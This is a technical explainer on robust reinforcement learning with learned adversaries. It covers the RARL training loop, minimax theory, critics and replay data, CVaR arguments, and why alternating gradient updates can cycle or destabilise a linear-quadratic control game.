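# Training schemes for robust reinforcement learning with learned adversaries

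## The game, the networks and the stored data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers mostly do this in a simulator, because teaching a real robot to walk by trial and error is slow and expensive. But a robot whose controller works well in simulation may fall when the real floor has less friction than the simulated one, or when somebody bumps into it. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce controllers that keep working under such changes.

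One approach trains two programs at once. The protagonist learns the task, and the adversary learns to disturb the protagonist so that its score drops. The names come from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017); other papers call the protagonist the "agent", "controller" or "defender". Both programs learn from the same experience, and in many schemes from the same estimate of what their actions are worth, so every change in one alters what the other learns from, which makes training unstable.

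### A robot and a push

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that Pinto and colleagues used in their tests, is a good running example. It has four rigid links and three motorised joints. At each time step the controller reads the state, $s$, which consists of 11 numbers, including joint angles and velocities. It then sends the joints a set of commands, called the action, $a$. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions, and here it is a neural network. A policy may be deterministic, giving one action for each state, or stochastic, giving a probability distribution from which the program draws an action. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and returns a reward, $r$, for instance for moving forward.

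The policy should make the discounted return as large as possible:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its full value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 90 per cent at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process.

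Now let an adversary push on Hopper's foot. It reads the same state and chooses a force, $b$, according to its own policy, $\nu$. The setting becomes a two-player zero-sum Markov game, which consists of

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, which gives the odds of each next state once both players have acted;
- a reward $r(s, a, b)$, which the protagonist receives while the adversary receives $-r(s, a, b)$;
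- a discount factor $\gamma$.

"Zero-sum" refers to the two rewards, which cancel. Write $J(\pi, \nu)$ for the protagonist's expected discounted return when the two policies meet. The max-min objective is then

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu).$$

Each candidate policy is judged by its return against the adversary that hurts it most. The goal is to find the policy for which this worst-case return is highest. No adversary of the permitted kind can push that policy's return below this value.

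Pinto and colleagues reasoned that an error in the simulator's physics acts like an extra force. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact point against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force should therefore withstand changed physics, so training against pushes on the foot should prepare a robot for a slippery floor. This is a hypothesis, and it can only hold for changes whose effects the permitted forces can reproduce. The size of the forces also matters, because the scheme reduces to ordinary training at zero force, while an adversary with too much force can always stop the protagonist, which then has nothing to learn from.

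### Who moves first

In a game, the best a player can do may depend on who commits first. Suppose Hopper can brace left or right, and one push will come from the left or the right. The table gives the protagonist's payoff.

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 1 | −1 |
| Brace right | −1 | 1 |

If the protagonist must fix its action first, the adversary pushes from the other side and the payoff is −1 whichever way the robot braces, so the max-min over fixed actions is −1. If the adversary must fix its push first, the protagonist braces against it and gets 1, so the min-max is 1. The two values become equal when both players can randomise. A protagonist that braces left or right on a coin flip earns 0 on average against any push chosen without seeing the coin, and the adversary can hold it to that average by flipping a coin to choose its push. Von Neumann's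 minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the two values are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game with randomised play, and Shapley extended it to Markov games in 1953.

Flipping a coin helps the protagonist only if the adversary cannot see the result. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) traces this to whether the adversary network receives the protagonist's action as an input. An adversary with that input moves second at every time step, so it can respond to the brace the robot chose. The payoff then returns to −1, and randomising gains the protagonist nothing. An adversary that receives only the state must choose without knowing the action, so the protagonist's best policy may be stochastic.

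Garrido-Merchán illustrates the point with an adversary that can set the odds of success between 0.6 and 0.9 for one action, while the other action has fixed odds of 0.7. This example doesn't really distinguish the two games, because an adversary that commits in advance would also choose 0.6, since lowering the first action's odds doesn't change the second's. The order of moves matters only when the adversary has to spare one action to hinder another, as with a single push that must come from one side or the other.

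Whether a deterministic policy can be optimal depends on the exact form of the disturbance. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares two games in which an adversary interferes with the executed action. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power. In the replacement game, the adversary's action $b$ replaces the protagonist's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the mixing game, the protagonist always executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. Tessler and colleagues proved that in the replacement game some deterministic policy is optimal and the order of moves makes no difference, even among deterministic policies. They also proved that neither property holds in general for the mixing game.

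A one-step task shows why. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, the reward is the square of the executed action, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Under replacement, the expected payoff is $0.5a^2 + 0.5b^2$. Each player controls its own term, so the protagonist plays 1 or −1, the adversary plays 0, and the payoff is 0.5 regardless of who moves first. Under mixing, the payoff is $((a+b)/2)^2$. An adversary that knows $a$ plays $-a$ and reduces the payoff to 0. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is 0, and the protagonist gets 0.25. A protagonist that chooses between 1 and −1 by coin flip guarantees itself the same 0.25 on average without knowing $b$.

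A max-min value therefore depends on the two policy classes. The definition in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on the theory of such games, takes a class of controller policies and a class of adversary policies as given. Restricting the protagonist to deterministic policies can also leave it with a policy that is not part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a search over all deterministic policies in which an adversary finds the worst model for each. The search selects the best deterministic policy, but the protagonist might do better with another policy if the adversary kept its strategy fixed.

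The training schedule also introduces an order of moves. Garrido-Merchán notes that if the adversary trains to convergence before each protagonist update, the protagonist commits and the adversary replies, while if both update at the same rate, the game is closer to a simultaneous one. The two games have the same value over all stochastic policies, but a neural network of a given size can represent only some of those policies, and the theorem does not guarantee equal values over that smaller set.

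### What the adversary may control

The most literal choice is to let the adversary apply forces to the robot's body. The adversary has its own action space, which can differ from the protagonist's. On Hopper, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot, while the protagonist controls three joints. The designer can aim the force at a known weak point.

An adversary with access to the executed action can alter the protagonist's commands directly. The two schemes of Tessler and colleagues correspond to different physical disturbances. Replacing the protagonist's action with the adversary's resembles an occasional sudden shove to the robot, and mixing the two actions resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

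The adversary may instead alter what the protagonist observes. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, a 2022 paper on attacks against safety-constrained policies, the adversary's action is to output a false state. The protagonist responds to this false state, but the environment updates from the true one. The adversary moves before the protagonist because its output is the protagonist's input.

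Finally, the adversary may set physical parameters of the simulator, such as mass or friction, either once per episode (one run of the task from start to finish) or at every step. An adversary that can change them at every step is much stronger. For example, it can change the floor's friction at the instant a foot lands, which makes the floor harder to walk on than any real one. A policy trained against such an adversary may be needlessly cautious on floors with constant friction.

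### Critics and policy gradients

Returns arrive late and vary from run to run, so most methods train a further network to predict them. A critic, $Q(s, a)$, estimates the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. It learns from single steps. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the one-step temporal-difference target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \text{ drawn from } \pi(s'),$$

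and training reduces the squared difference between $y$ and $Q(s, a)$. Part of the target is observed, namely the reward. The rest is the critic's own estimate of everything that follows.

A three-cell corridor from Garrido-Merchán shows the effect. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true value of stepping right is 0.976 in the middle cell and 0.857 in the first. Suppose the critic initially returns zero everywhere. The first successful step out of the middle cell gives a target of 1, which raises the estimate for that cell. A successful step out of the first cell earns no reward, so its target is 0.9 times the critic's current estimate for the middle cell. Both good estimates and errors therefore spread backwards. For example, an error of 0.1 in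 the middle cell's estimate produces an error of 0.09 in the first cell's target.

Because the critic appears in its own target, each update also changes the target. The usual remedy is a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights slowly track the original's. This copy computes the target $y$, which is treated as a constant when taking gradients (a stop-gradient).

With two players, the critic can take both players' actions as input, $Q(s, a, b)$, and its target then needs a next action from each player. This joint critic can supply gradients to both policies. Alternatively, each player can have its own critic, which estimates value from the state and that player's action alone.

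A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's weights, $\theta$, so that the expected return rises. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, derives the two common forms. For a stochastic policy the gradient is the average of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s, a),$$

which makes actions with a high estimated return more probable. In practice programs usually subtract the average value of the state from $Q$, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. For a deterministic policy the gradient is the average of

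$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s, a) \quad \text{at } a = \pi_\theta(s).$$

The policy moves its action in the direction that increases $Q$, and an adversary with a joint critic moves its own action in the direction that decreases $Q$. Both updates depend on the critic's slope, which can be wrong at the point where the policy uses it even when the critic predicts returns well on average.

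### Fresh data and stored data

An on-policy method runs the current policy, learns from the resulting transitions and then discards them. An off-policy method can also learn from transitions produced by other policies, including earlier versions of the current policy. It stores transitions in a large replay buffer and repeatedly draws random batches from it, which greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed.

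Old data reflect old choices, and the importance ratio is the standard correction:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the old policy braced left half the time and the current one does so nine times in ten. Stored left braces then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and right braces a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In expectation, the weighted average of the old data equals the average that the current policy would have produced in that state. The weighting adds noise because the ratios multiply over a sequence of steps, so ten left braces in a row carry a weight of about 357. Deterministic policies have no useful ratio, since even a slightly different action had zero probability under the old policy.

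A one-step critic for a single learner does not need the importance-sampling ratio, because it takes the stored action as an input and the next action comes from the current policy. When the adversary is also learning, the stored reward and next state depend on what an earlier version of the adversary did as well. Garrido-Merchán points out that the correction therefore has to cover both players' policies.

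Adversarial schemes rarely invent their optimiser from scratch. Most of them build on one of five algorithms:

| Algorithm | Data | How it updates the policy |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) | On-policy | Improves the estimated return subject to a limit on how far the action probabilities may move in one update |
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | On-policy, with several passes over each fresh batch | Clips the importance ratio in the loss, so that large changes in probability bring no further gain |
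| DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) | Off-policy | Moves a deterministic policy along the critic's slope, with a replay buffer and target networks |
| TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) | Off-policy | Adds a second critic to DDPG and uses the lower estimate in the target, smooths the target with noise, and updates the policy less often than the critics |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Off-policy | Trains a stochastic policy on return plus a bonus for randomness |

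"Repeated sampling" is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean replay, where the program draws the same stored transition many times, which saves simulation but adds no new experience. It can also mean drawing several adversaries or disturbances for each protagonist update, so that the protagonist does not adapt to just one opponent. In work on language models, it commonly means drawing several outputs from one starting point and comparing their scores. A claim that "more sampling" helped is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning applies.

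### Testing against a new adversary

The protagonist's return against its adversary during training is a poor measure of robustness. A rising curve may mean that the protagonist has learned to handle attacks, or that the adversary has stopped finding good ones. Pinto and colleagues warned of a related problem, in which a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary overfits to that adversary's behavior.

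Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which one can compute the size of the error. It has two alternating states, two actions per player, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From the starting state, the first player's policy earns 6.71 against its training opponent. The value of the game there, meaning the most that any policy can guarantee, is 4.74, and the policy exceeds it because this opponent plays badly. If the first player keeps the same policy and the opponent switches to its best reply, the payoffs are −0.6 per visit to one state and 0.4 per visit to the other. The discounted return then falls to −1.26, which is all that the policy guarantees.

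The retrained-adversary test applies this calculation to networks. The experimenter freezes the finished protagonist, trains a new adversary against it from scratch, and reports the return the protagonist still earns. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* proves that, for attacks on observations, finding the worst attack against a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimal attacker. Any standard algorithm for such processes can therefore be used to train the attacker. Pinto and colleagues ran a version of the test in 2017. Ding used it on two-player video games, training new opponents to exploit each finished policy. He objected that many game-playing systems had shown their strength only against fixed programs or a few human players.

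The test can overestimate a policy's robustness because a poorly trained new adversary finds no weakness. The measured return is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case, apart from sampling noise. Several restarts and longer training tighten the bound, and a comparison between two protagonists is fair only if their adversaries have the same force limits and amount of training. The result also covers only the kind of disturbance that the new adversary controls. A policy that withstands every permitted push on the foot may still fail when the torso is heavier, which is why Pinto and colleagues separately varied mass and friction.

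## Two policies trained in turns on fresh data: RARL

Pinto and colleagues built Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or RARL, from two ordinary policies and a standard optimiser, without a replay buffer or a joint critic. Morimoto and Doya had proposed a method with an actor, a learned disturber and a critic in 2005, and RARL extends the idea to deep networks. RARL remains a reference method. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a library of 17 robust algorithms, with TRPO or PPO as its optimiser.

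### The training loop

Both policies are stochastic networks that read the current state. Training goes as follows:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Run $N_{\text{traj}}$ episodes in which the current protagonist acts and a frozen adversary pushes.
3. Update the protagonist on this batch with TRPO, then discard the batch. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the protagonist has had $N_\pi$ updates.
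4. Freeze the protagonist and run $N_{\text{traj}}$ new episodes against the current adversary.
5. Update the adversary on this batch with TRPO, then discard the batch. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the adversary has had $N_\nu$ updates.
6. Return to step 2. Stop after $N_{\text{iter}}$ rounds.

In both phases, the simulator records the state $s$, the protagonist's action $a$ (the joint commands), the adversary's action $b$ (the push), and the two rewards $r$ and $-r$ at each time step, which makes 18 numbers per step on Hopper. When the protagonist trains, its optimiser receives only $s$, $a$ and $r$, so the push affects the update only through the states and rewards that follow it. When the adversary trains, its optimiser receives only $s$, $b$ and $-r$.

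The protagonist's update solves

$$\max_\theta \; \text{mean}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, \hat{A}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{mean KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta) \le \delta.$$

Here $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average in that state. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, so $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy. The adversary solves the same problem with its own policy and actions and the opposite reward, and no gradient passes between the two networks.

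Exact methods for Markov games solve for an equilibrium at every iteration, which is usually intractable with continuous actions. Pinto and colleagues instead improved each policy slightly in turn, repeating this "until convergence". They did not prove that the loop converges, and alternating updates can fail even on a linear control problem.

### What each player's value estimate covers

Pinto and colleagues do not name an estimator for $\hat{A}$, writing only that RARL needs to "approximate the advantage function". Pinto's published training code takes its optimisers from rllab, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

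A common choice with TRPO is generalised advantage estimation. It fits a function $V(s)$ that predicts the return from a state, and computes the prediction error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

It then adds the errors that follow an action, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tests several adversarial schemes on top of TRPO, with code partly based on rllab. It uses $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.97$, so an error 20 steps after the action has about half the weight of an immediate one.

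Whichever estimator RARL uses, each optimiser sees only one player's actions. If $Q(s,a,b)$ is the expected return after both actions, the protagonist's advantage is therefore an average over pushes:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu(s)}\,[Q(s,a,b)] - V(s).$$

Suppose Hopper makes a sensible move and a hard push knocks it over in the same time step. The fall then lowers the estimate for that move. This error averages out, because the two players choose independently in each state and the same move also occurs with weaker pushes. But it adds noise, so the protagonist needs more episodes to learn which moves are good. A joint critic could separate the effect of the move from that of the push.

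### Why RARL discards its data, and the cost

While the adversary is frozen, it is part of the protagonist's environment, and its pushes are like any other random event. The protagonist therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process during that phase, a setting that suits TRPO.

This arrangement would fail with stored data. In the bracing game, a correct brace earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If the adversary goes from pushing from the left 80 per cent of the time to 20 per cent, the average reward for bracing left falls from 0.6 to −0.6. A learner that averages equal amounts of old and new data would estimate that reward at 0, even though bracing left now loses on average.

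An importance ratio for the adversary's action would correct the estimate. Old pushes from the left would get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and old pushes from the right a weight of 4, which would bring the average back to −0.6. But the learner would have to store each push and its probability. RARL doesn't need this correction because every batch comes from the adversary that the protagonist currently faces. The ratio in TRPO's objective covers only the learner's own action, and it starts at 1 in every update.

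The price is simulation. If a batch contains $B$ time steps, the whole run uses

$$N_{\text{iter}}\,(N_\pi + N_\nu)\,B$$

steps. With equal phases, half of them train the adversary. A protagonist that trained alone could have had the same number of updates for half the simulation, or twice as many for the same amount. Each batch also serves for only one update.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies RARL to driving, with 4,000 rounds of training, five updates per player in each round and a batch size of 400. If the batch size counts time steps, the run takes 4,000 × 10 × 400 = 16 million steps, 8 million for each player.

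PPO gets more training from each batch by passing over it several times. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) runs eight simulators in parallel for 2,048 steps each, and PPO makes ten passes over the resulting 16,384 steps. The players still take turns, with one update each per round.

One batch could also serve both players, since it contains both sides of every transition. Updating both at once would halve the total data collected, but each player would have trained against an opponent that changed at the same moment. TRPO's limit on each update would keep this mismatch small. RARL avoids it by always training the adversary on episodes with the newly updated protagonist.

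Even with fresh data, the length of each phase has to be chosen. The protagonist can overfit to one frozen adversary if its phase is long, but has little time to adapt before the pushes change if its phase is short. Pinto and colleagues do not report their values of $N_\pi$, $N_\nu$ or $N_{\text{traj}}$. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another application to driving, uses ten protagonist updates per phase and describes the phase lengths as chosen empirically.

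### Force limits and the worst percentile

A designer has to decide how hard the adversary may push. In Pinto's published environment code, the user sets the maximum force by hand, and the inverted pendulum example sets it to 6.

Pinto and colleagues connect this limit to conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that averages only the worst outcomes. Let $\rho$ be a policy's expected return under one version of the physics, and let the physics vary. The objective they start from is

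$$\rho_{RC} = \mathbb{E}\,[\rho \mid \rho \le \mathcal{Q}_\alpha(\rho)],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the average over the worst tenth of cases. EPOpt, an earlier method, finds such cases by varying mass and friction and keeping the episodes with the lowest returns. RARL trains an adversary instead. Pinto and colleagues argue that since the adversary minimises the protagonist's reward, "it ends up sampling trajectories from worst-percentile", and that a larger force limit corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$.

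This argument motivates the method but does not derive it. A percentile refers to a probability distribution, and RARL does not specify how likely a given push is. CVaR and the adversarial objective can also rank policies differently. Suppose the floor is chosen at random at the start of each episode. Policy A earns 10 on 90 per cent of floors, 5 on 9 per cent and 0 on the remaining 1 per cent. Policy B earns 3 on every floor. Over the worst tenth, A averages (9 × 5 + 1 × 0)/10 = 4.5 and B averages 3, so CVaR ranks A higher. An adversary free to choose the floor would hold A to 0 and B to 3, so training against it favours B.

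*ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) restricts the adversary in a way that does make it equivalent to CVaR. Its adversary changes the probabilities of the next states instead of applying a force. At each step it multiplies these probabilities by factors it chooses, and the product of the factors along an episode may not exceed a budget $\eta$. At the equilibrium of this game, the protagonist's policy is optimal for CVaR with $\alpha = 1/\eta$, if the networks can represent the optimal policies.

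In the floors example, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a budget of 10, so the adversary can make any floor at most ten times as likely. It raises the probability of the worst floor from 1 to 10 per cent and that of the next worst from 9 to 90 per cent. Policy A's expected return is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which equals its CVaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar equivalence for a learner that is also uncertain about which model it faces, again by bounding how much the adversary can change the probability of a path.

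RARL has no such bound. Godbout and colleagues call its CVaR objective "only an informal one", since a range of forces does not correspond to any particular $\alpha$. Their own adversary can only reweight next states that were already possible, whereas a push from RARL's adversary can send Hopper into a position it would never reach undisturbed. They also point out that limiting the disturbance at each time step separately allows the worst disturbance at every step, which may make the policy too cautious. Their guarantee, though, requires a simulator with random transitions whose probabilities the adversary can read and change.

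Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampling and make learning unstable. The danger is greatest early in training, when the protagonist can barely stand even when nothing pushes it. RARL starts both networks from random weights, but later users have trained the protagonist before introducing the adversary. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* first trains it alone for 200,000 steps, and the 2019 driving work starts from a policy with 5,000 iterations of ordinary training.

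### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and added a sixth, Ant, in the conference version. Every policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, for 100 iterations on the inverted pendulum and 500 on the other tasks.

The table gives the return of the best policy from each method, without any disturbance, plus or minus one standard deviation.

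| Task | What the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | All four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

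RARL's best policy scored about 7 per cent higher on HalfCheetah, 8 per cent higher on Walker2D and 3 per cent higher on Ant, but about 1 per cent lower on Hopper and Swimmer. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Hopper and Swimmer. Its results on Hopper also varied much less from run to run, so RARL reduced the number of failed training runs there without improving the best policy.

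These averages may make RARL look better than it is. If an iteration means one full round, RARL used at least twice as much simulation as TRPO at the same batch size. If each round also included more than one protagonist update, the protagonist was trained more than the TRPO baseline. The paper matches the number of iterations but does not report the amount of simulation.

Pinto and colleagues also ran the retrained-adversary test on each finished policy and ranked the policies by return. RARL's policies earned higher returns than TRPO's. The percentiles in these graphs rank training runs, so they are not evidence for the argument about the worst percentile of trajectories. The comparison also favours RARL because only its policies had been trained against similar pushes. The paper does not give the new adversaries' force limit or training time.

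The tests with changed physics are more informative, since neither method had trained under those conditions. HalfCheetah's torso, for example, had a mass of 6.36 in training and between about 3 and 8 in the tests, where the friction coefficient ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7. RARL's policies kept more of their return as mass or friction changed, and did better at most combinations of the two. These results appear only as graphs.

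The learned pushes suggest why training against forces might help with friction. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduces the foot's grip much as a slippery floor would. While the foot was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion. On the pendulum, it tilted a leaning pole further when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

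Pinto and colleagues argued against training with random forces or a fixed adversary, but their experiments did not test either alternative. Training with random pushes might also have helped the policy cope with a heavier torso or a slippery floor, so the comparison with plain TRPO cannot show how much of the gain came from the adversary's learning.

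## Why alternating updates can fail: a linear control problem

RARL alternates updates between its two policies, with no proof that this converges. Two small problems show what can go wrong even when both players know their gradients exactly. In one, each player controls a single number. In the other, a linear controller must stabilize a system against a linear disturbance, and some reasonable-looking update schedules make the system unstable.

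### Cycling and damping

Let $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player picks $x$ to raise $f$ and the other picks $y$ to lower it. The solution, or equilibrium, is $(0, 0)$. The slope of $f$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$ give

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x.$$

Squaring both and adding, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

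$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, an increase of about 0.5 per cent. The distance doubles in about 139 steps. A smaller step slows the growth but does not stop it. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the same formula in a study of image generators that train against a network trained to detect their output.

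Under alternating updates, the second player reacts to the new value $x'$:

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x'.$$

Under alternating updates, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ stays constant. Substituting $y' = y - \eta x'$ into $x'^2 + y'^2 + \eta x'y'$ gives $x'(x' - \eta y) + y^2$. Since $x' - \eta y = x$, this equals $x'x + y^2$, or $x^2 + \eta xy + y^2$. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version for payoff matrices and unequal step sizes. For $\eta$ below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse, so the players circle the solution for ever. At $\eta = 0.1$ the ellipse is nearly round, with its longest radius about 5 per cent greater than its shortest.

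The average of the points on this orbit does approach $(0, 0)$, with an error that shrinks as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar et al., 2025) proves the same rate for games in which players choose probabilities over actions, provided that some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability and the step size is small. Simultaneous updates appear limited to the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$. These results favour alternating updates, but they apply to the average over all steps. In deep reinforcement learning, the experimenter usually keeps the last network, and averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behaviour.

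Damping makes the last point converge. Give each player a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from zero, so that the game becomes

$$f_\tau(x, y) = xy - \tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2.$$

The simultaneous updates are then $x' = (1 - \eta\tau)x + \eta y$ and $y' = (1 - \eta\tau)y - \eta x$. The cross terms cancel again, and the squared distance changes by the factor $(1 - \eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2$. With $\eta = \tau = 0.1$ this factor is $0.99^2 + 0.01 = 0.9901$, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5 per cent a step. For the distance to shrink, the damping $\tau$ has to exceed roughly half the step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the factor is 1.000025 and the players still drift outwards.

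The penalty doesn't move the solution of this game because it pulls towards zero, where the solution already is. In most games it does move the solution. For example, if the payoff is $(x-1)(y-1)$ and the penalty still pulls towards zero with strength 0.1, the equilibrium moves from $(1, 1)$ to about $(0.89, 1.09)$. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes a trade-off for games over probabilities. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence, but an opponent may be able to exploit the resulting equilibrium in the original game, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the penalty. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) uses entropy regularisation, a bonus for random play, and shows that with proper choices of its strength the last iterate reaches the equilibrium of the original Markov game.

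Extrapolation avoids the shift. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and applies that gradient from the original point. On $xy$ this gives the same update as a damped step with $\tau = \eta$, so it shrinks the squared distance by the same factor of 0.9901. The correction vanishes at the true equilibrium, wherever that lies. Each update needs two gradient computations, but *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* includes a variant that needs only one because it reuses the previous trial gradient.

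### The linear-quadratic game

On $xy$, taking turns keeps the players on a bounded orbit. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that it gives no such protection in a standard model of robust control. The state $x$ is a vector that evolves linearly,

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t,$$

where $u$ is the protagonist's control and $w$ the disturbance. Control theory counts costs instead of rewards, so the protagonist minimises and the adversary maximises the expected total over an infinite run of

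$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t.$$

The first two terms penalize the protagonist for letting the state move away from zero and for using strong controls. The last term penalizes the adversary for applying force, and it replaces RARL's limit on that force. Only the starting state is random.

Under standard assumptions the equilibrium consists of two linear policies, $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so the "networks" are just the matrices $K$ and $L$. The combined system follows $x_{t+1} = (A - BK - CL)x_t$. It is stable, meaning that the state dies out, if every eigenvalue of that matrix has absolute value below 1. The total cost from a state $x$ is then $x^\top P x$, where $P$ solves

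$$P = Q + K^\top R_u K - L^\top R_w L + (A - BK - CL)^\top P (A - BK - CL).$$

The first three terms are the cost of the current step, and the last is the cost of everything after it. Differentiating this equation, and adding up the effect of a changed gain at every step of the run, gives the two policy gradients:

$$\nabla_K = 2\left[(R_u + B^\top P B)K - B^\top P(A - CL)\right]\Sigma$$

$$\nabla_L = 2\left[(C^\top P C - R_w)L - C^\top P(A - BK)\right]\Sigma$$

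Here $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of $x_t x_t^\top$ over the run. The protagonist updates by gradient descent and the adversary by gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues mostly used the natural gradient, which drops the factor $\Sigma$ and so does not depend on how often the run visits each state.

The cost is neither convex in $K$ nor concave in $L$, but every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. If training converges, it has therefore found an equilibrium. However, training may never converge, and it may make the system unstable along the way. The cost then has no finite value and its gradients are undefined. Zhang and colleagues gave both players exact gradients because sampling noise would only add to the instability.

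### A stable controller with no worst case

A one-dimensional system is enough to show the central condition. Let

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \text{cost} = x^2 + u^2 - g^2w^2, \qquad g = 2.$$

Without a disturbance, the state shrinks by the factor $1 - k$ each step, so any $k$ between 0 and 2 is stable. Now start at $x = 0$ and let the adversary push. The state is a weighted sum of past pushes, with weights $1, (1-k), (1-k)^2$ and so on. For $k$ between 0 and 1 these add up to $1/k$, so the state can be at most $1/k$ times as large as the push, measured by the root of the summed squares. A long constant push comes as close to that ratio as one likes. Since $x^2 + u^2 = (1 + k^2)x^2$, the worst-case gain from the push to the protagonist's cost is

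$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}{k}.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the gain is 2.24. A constant push of 1 holds the state at 2 and the control at −1, so the protagonist's cost is $4 + 1 = 5$ per step and the adversary's penalty is 4. The adversary's net payoff is therefore 1 per step. Doubling the push quadruples this payoff, so the adversary can always do better and has no best response.

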